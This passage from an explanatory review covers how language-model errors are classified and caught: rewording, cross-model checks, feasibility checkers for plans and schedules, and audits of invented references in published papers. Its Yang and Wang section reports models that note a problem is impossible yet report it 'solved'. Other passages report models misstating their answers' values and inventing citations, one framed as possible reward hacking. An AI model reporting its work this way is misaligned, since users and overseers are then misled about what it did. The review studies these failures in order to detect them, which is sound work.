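- A *persistent error* has none, and the model never expresses uncertainty.
- *Expressed uncertainty* also has no correct answer, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once.

Kim and colleagues call recoverable errors "semantic illusions", a term from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word differently, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

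| On repeated attempts, the model gives... | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer sometimes and a wrong one at other times | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Above 0 |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | High |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | 0 |

The table assumes that the model answers the original question incorrectly, never expresses uncertainty, and behaves the same way when the wording changes. Farquhar and colleagues call the sotorasib error a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would classify it as a semantic illusion because the model sometimes answers correctly. A persistent error can also vary between attempts. If a model invents a different dissertation title each time, semantic entropy easily detects the error, even though the model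 never gives the real title. Some papers, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, still use the older sense.

### How many errors does rewording correct?

Most errors were recoverable. Ten paraphrases worked nearly as well as all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 between the two sets of labels. The table shows the distribution of labels with ten paraphrases.

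| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Also invited to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The invitation moved most of the persistent errors into the uncertainty group. This is worth trying because it takes little effort, and a model that fabricates an answer under one instruction may express uncertainty under another.

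However, for the median "recoverable" question, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%. A user who tried a few wordings would mostly get more wrong answers and could not tell which answer was right.

A single correct answer may also be luck. If a model doesn't know a fact but guesses it correctly 5% of the time, and its guesses are independent, it will be right at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time, and the error will count as recoverable. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer easier to infer, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses. They say the persistent share is only an upper bound on how often the model cannot reach the right answer, because trying more wordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse.

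### Which errors do detectors flag?

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods included SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy. They gave the methods only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. The table shows averages for the seven detectors that use some form of uncertainty.

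| Instructions used for labelling | Result | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | Mean score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Short answer only | Missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Also invited to say "I don't know" | Mean score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Also invited to say "I don't know" | Missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty rather than to confident errors, which Kim and colleagues consider a failure. A reader who sees "I don't know" needs no further warning, and a detector can do well on a benchmark by flagging such replies while missing the confident errors that readers are less likely to check.

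That conclusion probably underrates the detectors, because each label applies to a question rather than to the answer that a detector checked. A model may give a confident wrong answer to the original question and say "I don't know" only when an instruction invites it to. Kim and colleagues would still label the question as expressed uncertainty, even though flagging the original answer would be useful. Without that instruction, this problem is smaller, but only 2% of the errors are in the uncertainty group, so its averages depend on relatively few questions.

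The persistent errors that remained after the invitation are more worrying. The model gave a wrong answer every time, even when it was allowed not to answer, and the detectors missed an average of 50% of these cases. But these cases made up only 4% of the errors, and the miss rate varied greatly between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

Among the uncertainty-based methods, detectors that used hidden states were the best at finding persistent errors. Those that relied on expressions of doubt in the answer were the worst, as one would expect if the model never expresses doubt about such errors. Of the same group, methods that compare several answers were the best at correcting recoverable errors.

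Persistent errors are much harder to correct than recoverable ones. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but less than 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend trying other wordings before adding outside knowledge. In their audit, most papers that considered both questions and called for new knowledge had never tested whether rewording would be enough.

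### Asking a different model

Different models may give different answers even when each is consistent with itself. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) present FINCH-ZK, a system that compares several models' answers to variations of a question. Some variations rephrase the question, and others ask the model to reason in steps or to split the question into parts.

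A judge model then compares every sentence of the original answer with every sample. It gives the sentence 0 if the sample supports it, 1 if the sample contradicts it and 0.5 if the sample does neither. The system averages each sentence's scores across the samples, giving more weight to those it rates as reliable, and flags the whole answer if any sentence's average is high enough to count as a contradiction.

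Goel and colleagues tested the system on FELM, a collection of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the errors. They gave SelfCheckGPT comparable settings and technical improvements to make the comparison fair. The table shows how well each method identified answers with errors.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| FINCH-ZK with samples from Claude 4 Sonnet only | 77.2% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
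| FINCH-ZK with samples from several models | 83.8% | 53.2% | 65.1% |

Using several models mainly reduced false alarms. The system still missed almost half of the faulty answers, about as many as SelfCheckGPT. Rewording the question without changing the model did not improve the F1 score.

Drawing more samples did not reliably help either. The F1 score was 64.6% with three samples, 66.7% with five and 64.5% with 20. Adding stronger models to the pool made it slightly better at detecting individual bad sentences but lowered the score for whole answers to 64.0%. Since the judge has to compare every sentence with every sample, a small number of samples seems better.

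### When the models learned from the same text

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 20% of questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 4% of the questions, and they will seldom give the same wrong answer. But if half of each model's errors come from misconceptions that both learned from the same websites, they will give the same wrong answer to at least 10% of the questions.

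The closest evidence comes from Simhi and colleagues, who measured how much their three models overlapped in what they knew and what they got wrong, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The facts that the models knew overlapped by about 0.82 for one collection of questions and 0.64 for the other. But among questions whose answers two models both knew, the ones they got wrong under other prompts overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16. A second model can therefore often catch a mistake that the first makes on a familiar fact, even if the two know many of the same facts.

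Invented details should also be relatively easy to catch this way. Anyone who asked all three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation would have known that at least two were wrong, because each gave a different title.

Simhi and colleagues measured overlap on facts that both models had answered correctly, so their result does not cover popular misconceptions that both had learned. Neither they nor Goel and colleagues compared models with more and less training text in common, which would be the direct test. Until someone does, several chatbots that agree on a widely repeated claim should not count as several independent sources.

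## How can an infeasible answer be caught?

Adding up the minutes shows whether a model has packed too much into a museum visit. Asking the model again is less reliable, because it may make the same mistake every time. When a task's requirements are explicit, an ordinary program can test an answer against each of them, regardless of how confident the model was or how sensible the text sounds.

### One broken constraint is enough

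Suppose a visitor is free from 10:00 to 17:00, which is 420 minutes, and asks a model for a plan to visit four museums. The model suggests 90 minutes in each museum and 40 minutes for each transfer.

| Line of the plan | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First museum | 90 | 90 |
| Tram to the second | 40 | 130 |
| Second museum | 90 | 220 |
| Walk to the third | 40 | 260 |
| Third museum | 90 | 350 |
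| Bus to the fourth | 40 | 390 |
| Fourth museum | 90 | 480 |

Each line reads well, yet the plan is 60 minutes too long.

The *feasible set* of a task contains every answer that satisfies all of its constraints. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, write constraints in the standard form, as quantities that must not exceed zero and quantities that must equal zero. In that notation, the feasible set is

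$$F = \{x : g_i(x) \le 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ and } h_j(x) = 0 \text{ for every } j\}$$

For the museum plan, one of the $g_i$ is the total minutes minus 420. It equals 60, so the plan lies outside $F$. Even if the plan fits the ticket budget and the opening hours, the visitor can't finish it by 17:00.

Benchmarks usually apply the same rule. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 business problems such as staff scheduling and delivery routing, gives no partial credit, so an answer that breaks one constraint counts the same as one that breaks them all. Tasks with many constraints are therefore hard to pass. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a plan in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips, must satisfy all 13 constraints to pass. If a model satisfied each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 51% of its plans would pass.

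### Ranges, units and dates

The simplest checks look at one value at a time. A quantity of goods can't be negative, and the shares of a budget can't add up to more than 100%. The checker in *ConstraintBench* begins with tests like these and also looks for missing fields and names that don't appear in the problem. In the bin-packing tasks, the most common violation was a reference to a bin that didn't exist.

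A rough estimate of the right size catches larger errors. For example, if a plan allows four minutes to walk four kilometres, the visitor would have to walk at 60 kilometres an hour. Such an estimate misses smaller errors, such as a birth year of 1978 instead of 1981, because the wrong answer is still within any sensible range.

Numbers must also be in the same unit before a program can compare them. If a plan adds 1.5 hours to 40 minutes and gets 41.5, a range check on the two inputs would miss the error. Tso and colleagues found that models made errors of scale when reporting on their own answers. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the return on one investment portfolio as 105.7 when the correct value was 0.1057. Tso and colleagues attribute this to writing a percentage in place of a decimal, but that alone would make the value 100 times too large, and it was 1,000 times too large.

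Dates have to agree with each other and with the calendar. A doctorate can't be dated before its holder's birth, and a booking can't be for Tuesday 7 October 2026, because that day is a Wednesday. A calendar routine checks dates more reliably than a model's judgment does. A model judging news videos treated 29 February 2024 as nonexistent, but a calendar routine would have accepted it.

Checks on decimals need a tolerance, because a model that rounds its numbers will seldom satisfy an equation exactly. Guo and Bereyhi use 0.000001 for limits and between 0.0001 and 0.01 for equations. In one of their problems, loosening the tolerance for equations made more answers count as feasible, so a feasibility rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance used.

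### Simulating a plan step by step

Some plans fail because of the order of their steps, even though each step is possible on its own. A program can detect this by simulating the plan. Every action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *effects*, which change the situation for the next action.

The standard example is Blocksworld, a toy problem in which a robot hand rearranges blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) lists the rules. The hand can pick up a block only if the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to put A on B. A model proposes three steps: take C off A, pick up A, put A on B.

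| Step | Preconditions | Situation before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take C off A | C is clear, hand is empty | Both true | Allowed, and the hand now holds C |
| Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, hand is empty | The hand holds C | Fails |
| Put A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | Never reached | |

The plan forgets to put C down. A careful reader would notice this in three steps but could easily miss it in thirty.

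*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a plan as *executable* if, starting from the initial state $s_0$, each action $a_t$ can be applied in the state before it to produce the next state, $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$. The plan is *valid* if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. The usual tool for checking plans is VAL, a program that reads tasks written in a formal planning language. For an invalid plan, VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes.

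In tests of six prompting methods, plans failed mainly because they included an action whose preconditions had not been met. Depending on the method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained such an action, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that ran to the end but missed the goal were much rarer. The four models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. All four are old and none was trained to reason at length, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

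The same models did worse when they acted one step at a time in a simulated environment. The best configuration solved 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 78% when a model wrote the whole plan first. The agents could check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that a validator should intercept each impossible action before the agent carries it out, rather than leaving the agent to decide when to check.

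### How often recent models give feasible answers

Early language models were very poor at planning. *PlanBench* (2022) reported that GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld test cases. Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on newly written tasks and checked every plan with a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, and the best conventional planning program solved 234.

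Results on schedules and other optimisation problems are more uneven. The best of six models in *ConstraintBench*, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the problems. Averaged over the models, the share of feasible answers was 85% for choosing warehouse locations and 0.8% for assigning workers to tasks. Many of the failures in project planning occurred because models gave tasks less time than the problem specified.

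Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems taken from established collections and rewritten as ordinary text. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of them, and the average across all models was 15.2%. The models had to output only the schedule, without tools, and mostly ran at their default settings, so some of the differences between models may reflect how much each one reasons by default. The models produced fewer feasible schedules when the same problems were worded differently, and changing the order of the constraints had the clearest effect. The order of the constraints doesn't affect which schedules satisfy them, so the models were evidently not working from the constraints alone.

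The newest models still break simple rules on hard problems. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gave three of them 50 very difficult Sudoku puzzles in October 2026. Most of the wrong grids they returned had a repeated digit in a row, column or box (12 from GPT-6.1 Sol, 4 from GPT-6 Astra and 3 from Claude Opus 5.5). A few lines of code can find a repeated digit, and feasibility checks are attractive mainly because they take much less effort than solving the problem.

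### Returning the violation to the model

When a checker rejects an answer, it can also report to the model which constraint failed and by how much, for instance "480 minutes planned, 420 available". The model could then drop one museum and its transfer, which brings the total down to 350 minutes, or shorten every visit to 75 minutes, which uses exactly 420.

Researchers developed this approach for planning and called it LLM-Modulo. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a version for TravelPlanner. A language model writes a plan, a second step converts it to a fixed format, and a set of *critics*, mostly small programs that each test one constraint, report any violations back to the model. The loop ends when the plan passes every critic or after ten rounds. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports that the loop raised the share of passing plans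 from 2.2%, when the model only reasoned step by step, to 15%, which means 85% still failed.

Guo and Bereyhi measured the effect on two newer models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In their main problem, the model divides a fixed amount of transmission power among several radio channels to send as much data as possible. It must give exactly one value per channel, no value can be negative, and the values together can't exceed the power available. If an answer is invalid, the checker sends back a message that, for example, states the total used and the limit and asks the model to try again. Each result covers 30 random problems of a given size.

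| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | About 50% valid with 90 channels | Above 50% with up to 130 channels |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Above 50% with up to 170 channels | Above 90% with 200 channels |

Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of producing a valid answer, five attempts would produce at least one valid answer 97% of the time.

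In the remaining failures, models typically exceeded the limit slightly when there were few channels and returned the wrong number of values when there were many. The loop is also slow for this problem, since a conventional algorithm finds the best answer in milliseconds.

The feedback has to come from a reliable checker. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that criticised their own plans sometimes made them worse, and the improvement came from a sound external verifier. In its own experiments, precise feedback only occasionally corrected a near miss. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried using a second call to the same model, with no tools of its own, as a critic. Impossible actions ended 66% of the attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's objections also used up steps, so 15.0% of the attempts reached the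 step limit, compared with 0.6% without it.

A model can identify all the constraints and still produce a plan that fails the checks. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tested models on 50 requests in an adapted version of TravelPlanner that gives feedback. Qwen3-4B identified all the constraints for 84% of the requests and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 86%, but only 16% of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's.

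Sometimes a program can repair the answer without asking the model again. If the powers assigned to the radio channels add up to 42 and the limit is 40, multiplying each one by 40/42 brings the total down to the limit. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) builds a repair step into its system and reports feasible answers every time on seven kinds of optimisation problem. A competing system without this step produced feasible answers 80% to 100% of the time with one answer per problem, and on one kind of problem it reached only 94% with eight answers to choose from. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the model's infeasible answer as the starting point for a search that changes one variable at a time to reduce the violations. This works best when the model's answer is nearly right.

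### When no feasible answer exists

Suppose the visitor insists on seeing all four museums for at least 90 minutes each, and no transfer takes less than 40 minutes. Then every possible plan breaks a constraint, not just the first one, so the feasible set is empty. The right response is to say that no plan works. A loop that only returns violations would keep triggering new attempts until it reached its limit.

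For some types of problem, an optimisation program can prove that no plan meets every constraint, which five rejected plans can't do. Gurobi, the program used in *ConstraintBench*, can also extract a minimal set of conflicting constraints. For the museums, this set contains the number of visits, their minimum length, the transfer time and the seven-hour window, since relaxing any one of them enough would make a plan possible. The visitor can then decide which to relax. *ATLAS* (2025), a travel-planning system, similarly distinguishes invalid plans from unsatisfiable constraints. When its checker labels the constraints unsatisfiable, the system searches for more options, such as other flights or hotels.

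On their own, models have often invented solutions to unsolvable tasks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview identified only 27% of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. When the researchers replaced the familiar names with random ones, it identified 16% and gave a complete but useless plan for 79%. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from a single task. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts.

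Similar tests exist in mathematics. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes ReliableMath, which contains 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. For *BrokenMath* (2025), a language model changed theorems from 2025 competitions into false but plausible ones, and an expert checked them. The best reply disproves the false theorem and recovers the original, and the worst is a convincing attempt to prove it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets of mostly unanswerable questions, found that additional training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

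The most recent evidence is more encouraging. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other has a single changed value or assumption that makes it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. Under the given loads, the beam's left end has to rise by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but the model could end its reply with either "solved" or "cannot solve".

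Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems did not reliably predict whether a model would reject impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 solvable problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems to Opus 4.8's 7. A model with many rejections may also be rejecting problems for reasons other than impossibility. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

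Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together missed 12 impossible problems, although they pointed out the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of them, the model then solved a corrected version of the problem, for instance by ignoring the gauge, and still reported "solved". An engineer who reads the whole reply would see the warning and might even prefer the corrected calculation, but a program that reads only the final status would pass on numbers for a different problem from the one posed. AI systems sorted these replies, although Yang and Wang also compared the numbers with the correct solutions.

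They then retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of flaw and a reason.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected: "flawed" | Solvable problems solved: "cannot solve" | Solvable problems solved: "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
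| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new options nearly eliminated the missed flaws and are one of the easiest remedies available. But three of the models solved fewer of the solvable problems, so developers should test the options on both solvable and impossible problems before adopting them. They should also repeat the test, because results can differ between runs. With the original options, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in this one, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had changed or its answers varied.

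Agents face a related problem when they lack a tool that a task requires. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates such cases by removing a necessary tool from solvable tasks, and measures whether the agent stops.

### What a feasibility check can miss

A program can only test the constraints that someone has written down. The museum checker would accept a 350-minute plan for a Monday when all the museums are closed, unless it had their opening days. TravelPlanner partly addresses this by testing eight "commonsense" constraints as well as five hard ones such as the budget, but someone had to think of each constraint in advance.

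Most people also state their requirements in prose, and converting prose into constraints can introduce errors. "Back by five" could mean leaving the last museum at 17:00 or reaching the hotel by then. If the program uses the wrong reading, it may approve a plan that the visitor can't follow, and the formal check will make that plan look more trustworthy than it is. Tso and colleagues say that for most practical purposes it is more reliable to have a model formulate the problem and an optimisation program solve it. This removes most arithmetic errors but makes it even more important to formulate the problem correctly.

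The answer must also be translated into a form that a program can check. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to convert plans into a formal language for an automatic checker, and some plans came back as "unknown" rather than valid or invalid. Counting the unknown plans as valid can make the system look more accurate than it is. The checker in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces each action in the wrong format with the permitted action whose spelling is closest. This avoids rejecting a plan over a typing error, but the program may then check a step that the model did not propose.

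A correct feasibility check does not measure how good an answer is. In many factory schedules, the steps of each job must happen in order and each machine can handle only one job at a time. Running a single step at a time across the whole factory satisfies both rules but could take many times longer than necessary. In *ConstraintBench*, the six models produced 102 feasible answers about where to open warehouses, and none came within 0.1% of the lowest possible cost. The median answer cost 9.4% more than that minimum.

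A checker has to calculate the value of an answer, because the value the model reports can be wrong. Each of the six models misreported the value of its answer on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value.

An answer can also pass a feasibility check while relying on false information. If the model invents a tram that takes ten minutes, the four visits and three transfers add up to 390 minutes, and the plan passes. The checker would need a real timetable to find the mistake.

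## How can invented references and names be caught?

Readers can catch invented references, software packages and court cases by looking them up, because real ones should appear in an index. A scholarly reference gives a work's authors, year, title and journal, and often an identifier such as a *DOI* (digital object identifier), a code that should lead to the work's web page. A model can make all of these look right for an article that doesn't exist.

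### Why reading the reference isn't enough

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference that an AI model invented. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*.

| Part | Why it looks right |
|---|---|
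| First author | Has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers |
| Co-authors | Have published with the first author |
| Title | Shares words with the authors' real titles |
| Volume and pages | The volume fits the year, and the pages fit the volume |
| DOI | Begins like the journal's other DOIs, but leads to no publication |

A psychologist would have no reason to reject this reference on sight. The DOI gives it away, but only to someone who follows it.

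A reference can be invented even if it names a famous author. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the people named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any known researcher, but those who did match had published 68.8% more than people named in comparable real references.

### Looking up one reference

A checking program separates the reference into its title, authors, journal, year and identifier, then searches an index for the title. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed, which covers biomedical research, and three more general indexes, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

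Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since one typing error would turn a real article into a suspected fake. Topaz and colleagues therefore ignored capitals and punctuation and measured how similar two titles were:

$$r = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of characters in the stretches that the two titles share, and $T$ is the total number of characters in both titles. A title with a similarity of at least 0.90 became a candidate, and a person reviewed each one.

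That review is necessary because titles that differ by only one word can belong to different papers. "Attention Is All You Need" and "Attention Is Not All You Need" are the main titles of two different machine learning papers. The titles have 25 and 29 characters, and the second contains all 25 characters of the first in order, so their similarity is 50/54, or about 0.93.

The program also checks where the identifier leads. One model paired the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Topaz and colleagues called a reference *verifiable* if an identifier led to the paper with that title, a *partial match* if the title was real but no identifier led to it, and *fabricated* if none of the indexes had the title.

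A search for the Schleider reference might return real articles by the same authors, but none with that title. Someone would then search the web, and then open volume 18 of the journal at page 351. The journal's own archive is the best evidence, because a general index can have gaps.

Comparing titles by meaning instead of spelling makes invented references harder to catch. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a model that measures similarity of meaning to check that the works in some test questions did not exist. In a trial, the method recognised all 30 pairs of near-duplicates, but it treated 3 of 6 pairs of related papers as the same. Naboulsi only lost some usable questions this way, but a reference checker that made the same mistake could approve an invented title because a real paper covers the same topic.

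### Real works flagged, invented details missed

Lookups also flag real works. For their article in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The checker ranked the publications by how suspicious their references were, and *Nature* checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the references were genuine, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

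Some of the genuine references had unusual formatting that the checker failed to recognise. The unclear cases included articles supposedly from regional, non-English journals, which a general index may not cover. A missing DOI also makes a real paper harder to find. These errors would mostly affect authors who cite local or older work, so someone should check a flagged reference by hand before accusing the author.

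A checker can also make the opposite error and approve a reference with invented details. Of the 7,581 verifiable references in the study by Topaz and colleagues, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% of those with checkable authors had the right author list. The models usually got the first author right and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same share of verifiable references (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of its verifiable references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. A checker that looks only at titles would miss all of these mistakes. They are less serious than a nonexistent article, because the reader can still find the paper.

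An invented reference can also replace a real source that the author meant to cite. *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Public databases had no record of most of the references. Looking up the numbers in PubMed would have given the correct details without a language model.

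The indexes may also become less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication. They accepted a reference if several papers had cited a work with that title, so they could have missed an invented reference that authors had copied from one another. Repeated inventions are probably still uncommon. When Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 published passages that had each cited an invented reference, the models usually invented a different one.

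### How many invented references reach published papers?

The largest recent audit, by Zhao and colleagues, covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review).

Their program matched 95.1% of the references on the first attempt. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and extract the titles again more carefully, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these on Google Scholar.

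Some references remain unmatched for ordinary reasons, such as a garbled title or an obscure journal. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline for ordinary errors and counted only the excess above it. If 1.0% of references were unmatched before and 1.4% are now, they would attribute 0.4% to language models, without identifying which references those are.

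By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. That came to 12,738 invented references in one month. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. Almost two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result.

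The baseline is the main weakness. If authors have started to cite more web pages, software or other works that indexes cover poorly, some of the excess consists of real references. But the excess was larger in arXiv fields where more authors seem to write with language models (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers that show signs of it. Ordinary errors alone would not easily explain that pattern.

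A study published in PNAS in October 2026 gives a far smaller number. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers on science, engineering and computing. They flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers, and two experts confirmed 85.8% of a sample of 400. Topaz and several of the same colleagues had published a similar audit of medical papers in *The Lancet* in May.

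| | Zhao and colleagues | PNAS study | *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| References checked | 111 million | 21.6 million | 97.1 million |
| References included | With or without an identifier | Only those with a DOI | Only those with a PubMed number |
| What counts as invented | Unmatched titles in excess of the old rate | Title not found in databases | Title not found in databases |
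| Period of the result | 2025 | January 2023 to March 2026 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Result | 146,932 (estimate) | 1,135 (flagged) | 4,046 (flagged) |

The PNAS study flagged about one reference in 19,000, while even the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues found in August 2025 was about one in 480. The periods and fields differ, but the *Lancet* audit shows that these can't be the main reason for the gap, because it used the same medical archive as part of Zhao and colleagues' larger audit. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives the *Lancet* audit's rate at the end of 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. The papers Zhao and colleagues took from that archive had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many.

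The most likely explanation for the missing invented references is that the studies required an identifier. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* notes that the *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. If publishing software adds these numbers only to references it can match to a real article, most invented references will never receive one. Only about 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be invented to account for nearly all of the missing ones, which is plausible. The PNAS study included only references with a DOI, which may have had a similar effect.

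The smaller audits also do not measure how many invented references they missed. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reprints part of the *Lancet* letter, reports that about 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, but that the design could not estimate how many the system missed. The smaller counts are therefore better for finding particular papers to correct, but the larger estimate is probably closer to the true scale of the problem.

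All three audits found an increase. In the PNAS study, the share of papers with at least one flagged reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23.0 in the first quarter of 2026. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) notes that this does not prove AI wrote every flagged reference, since authors make mistakes too.

### What publishers catch

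Many invented references get through existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that his company's checker flags about ten times as many references in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work, which suggests that publishers remove a large share. The less favourable bioRxiv comparison can also be right, because it includes only papers that a journal eventually accepted and leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political science journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she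 had rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason.

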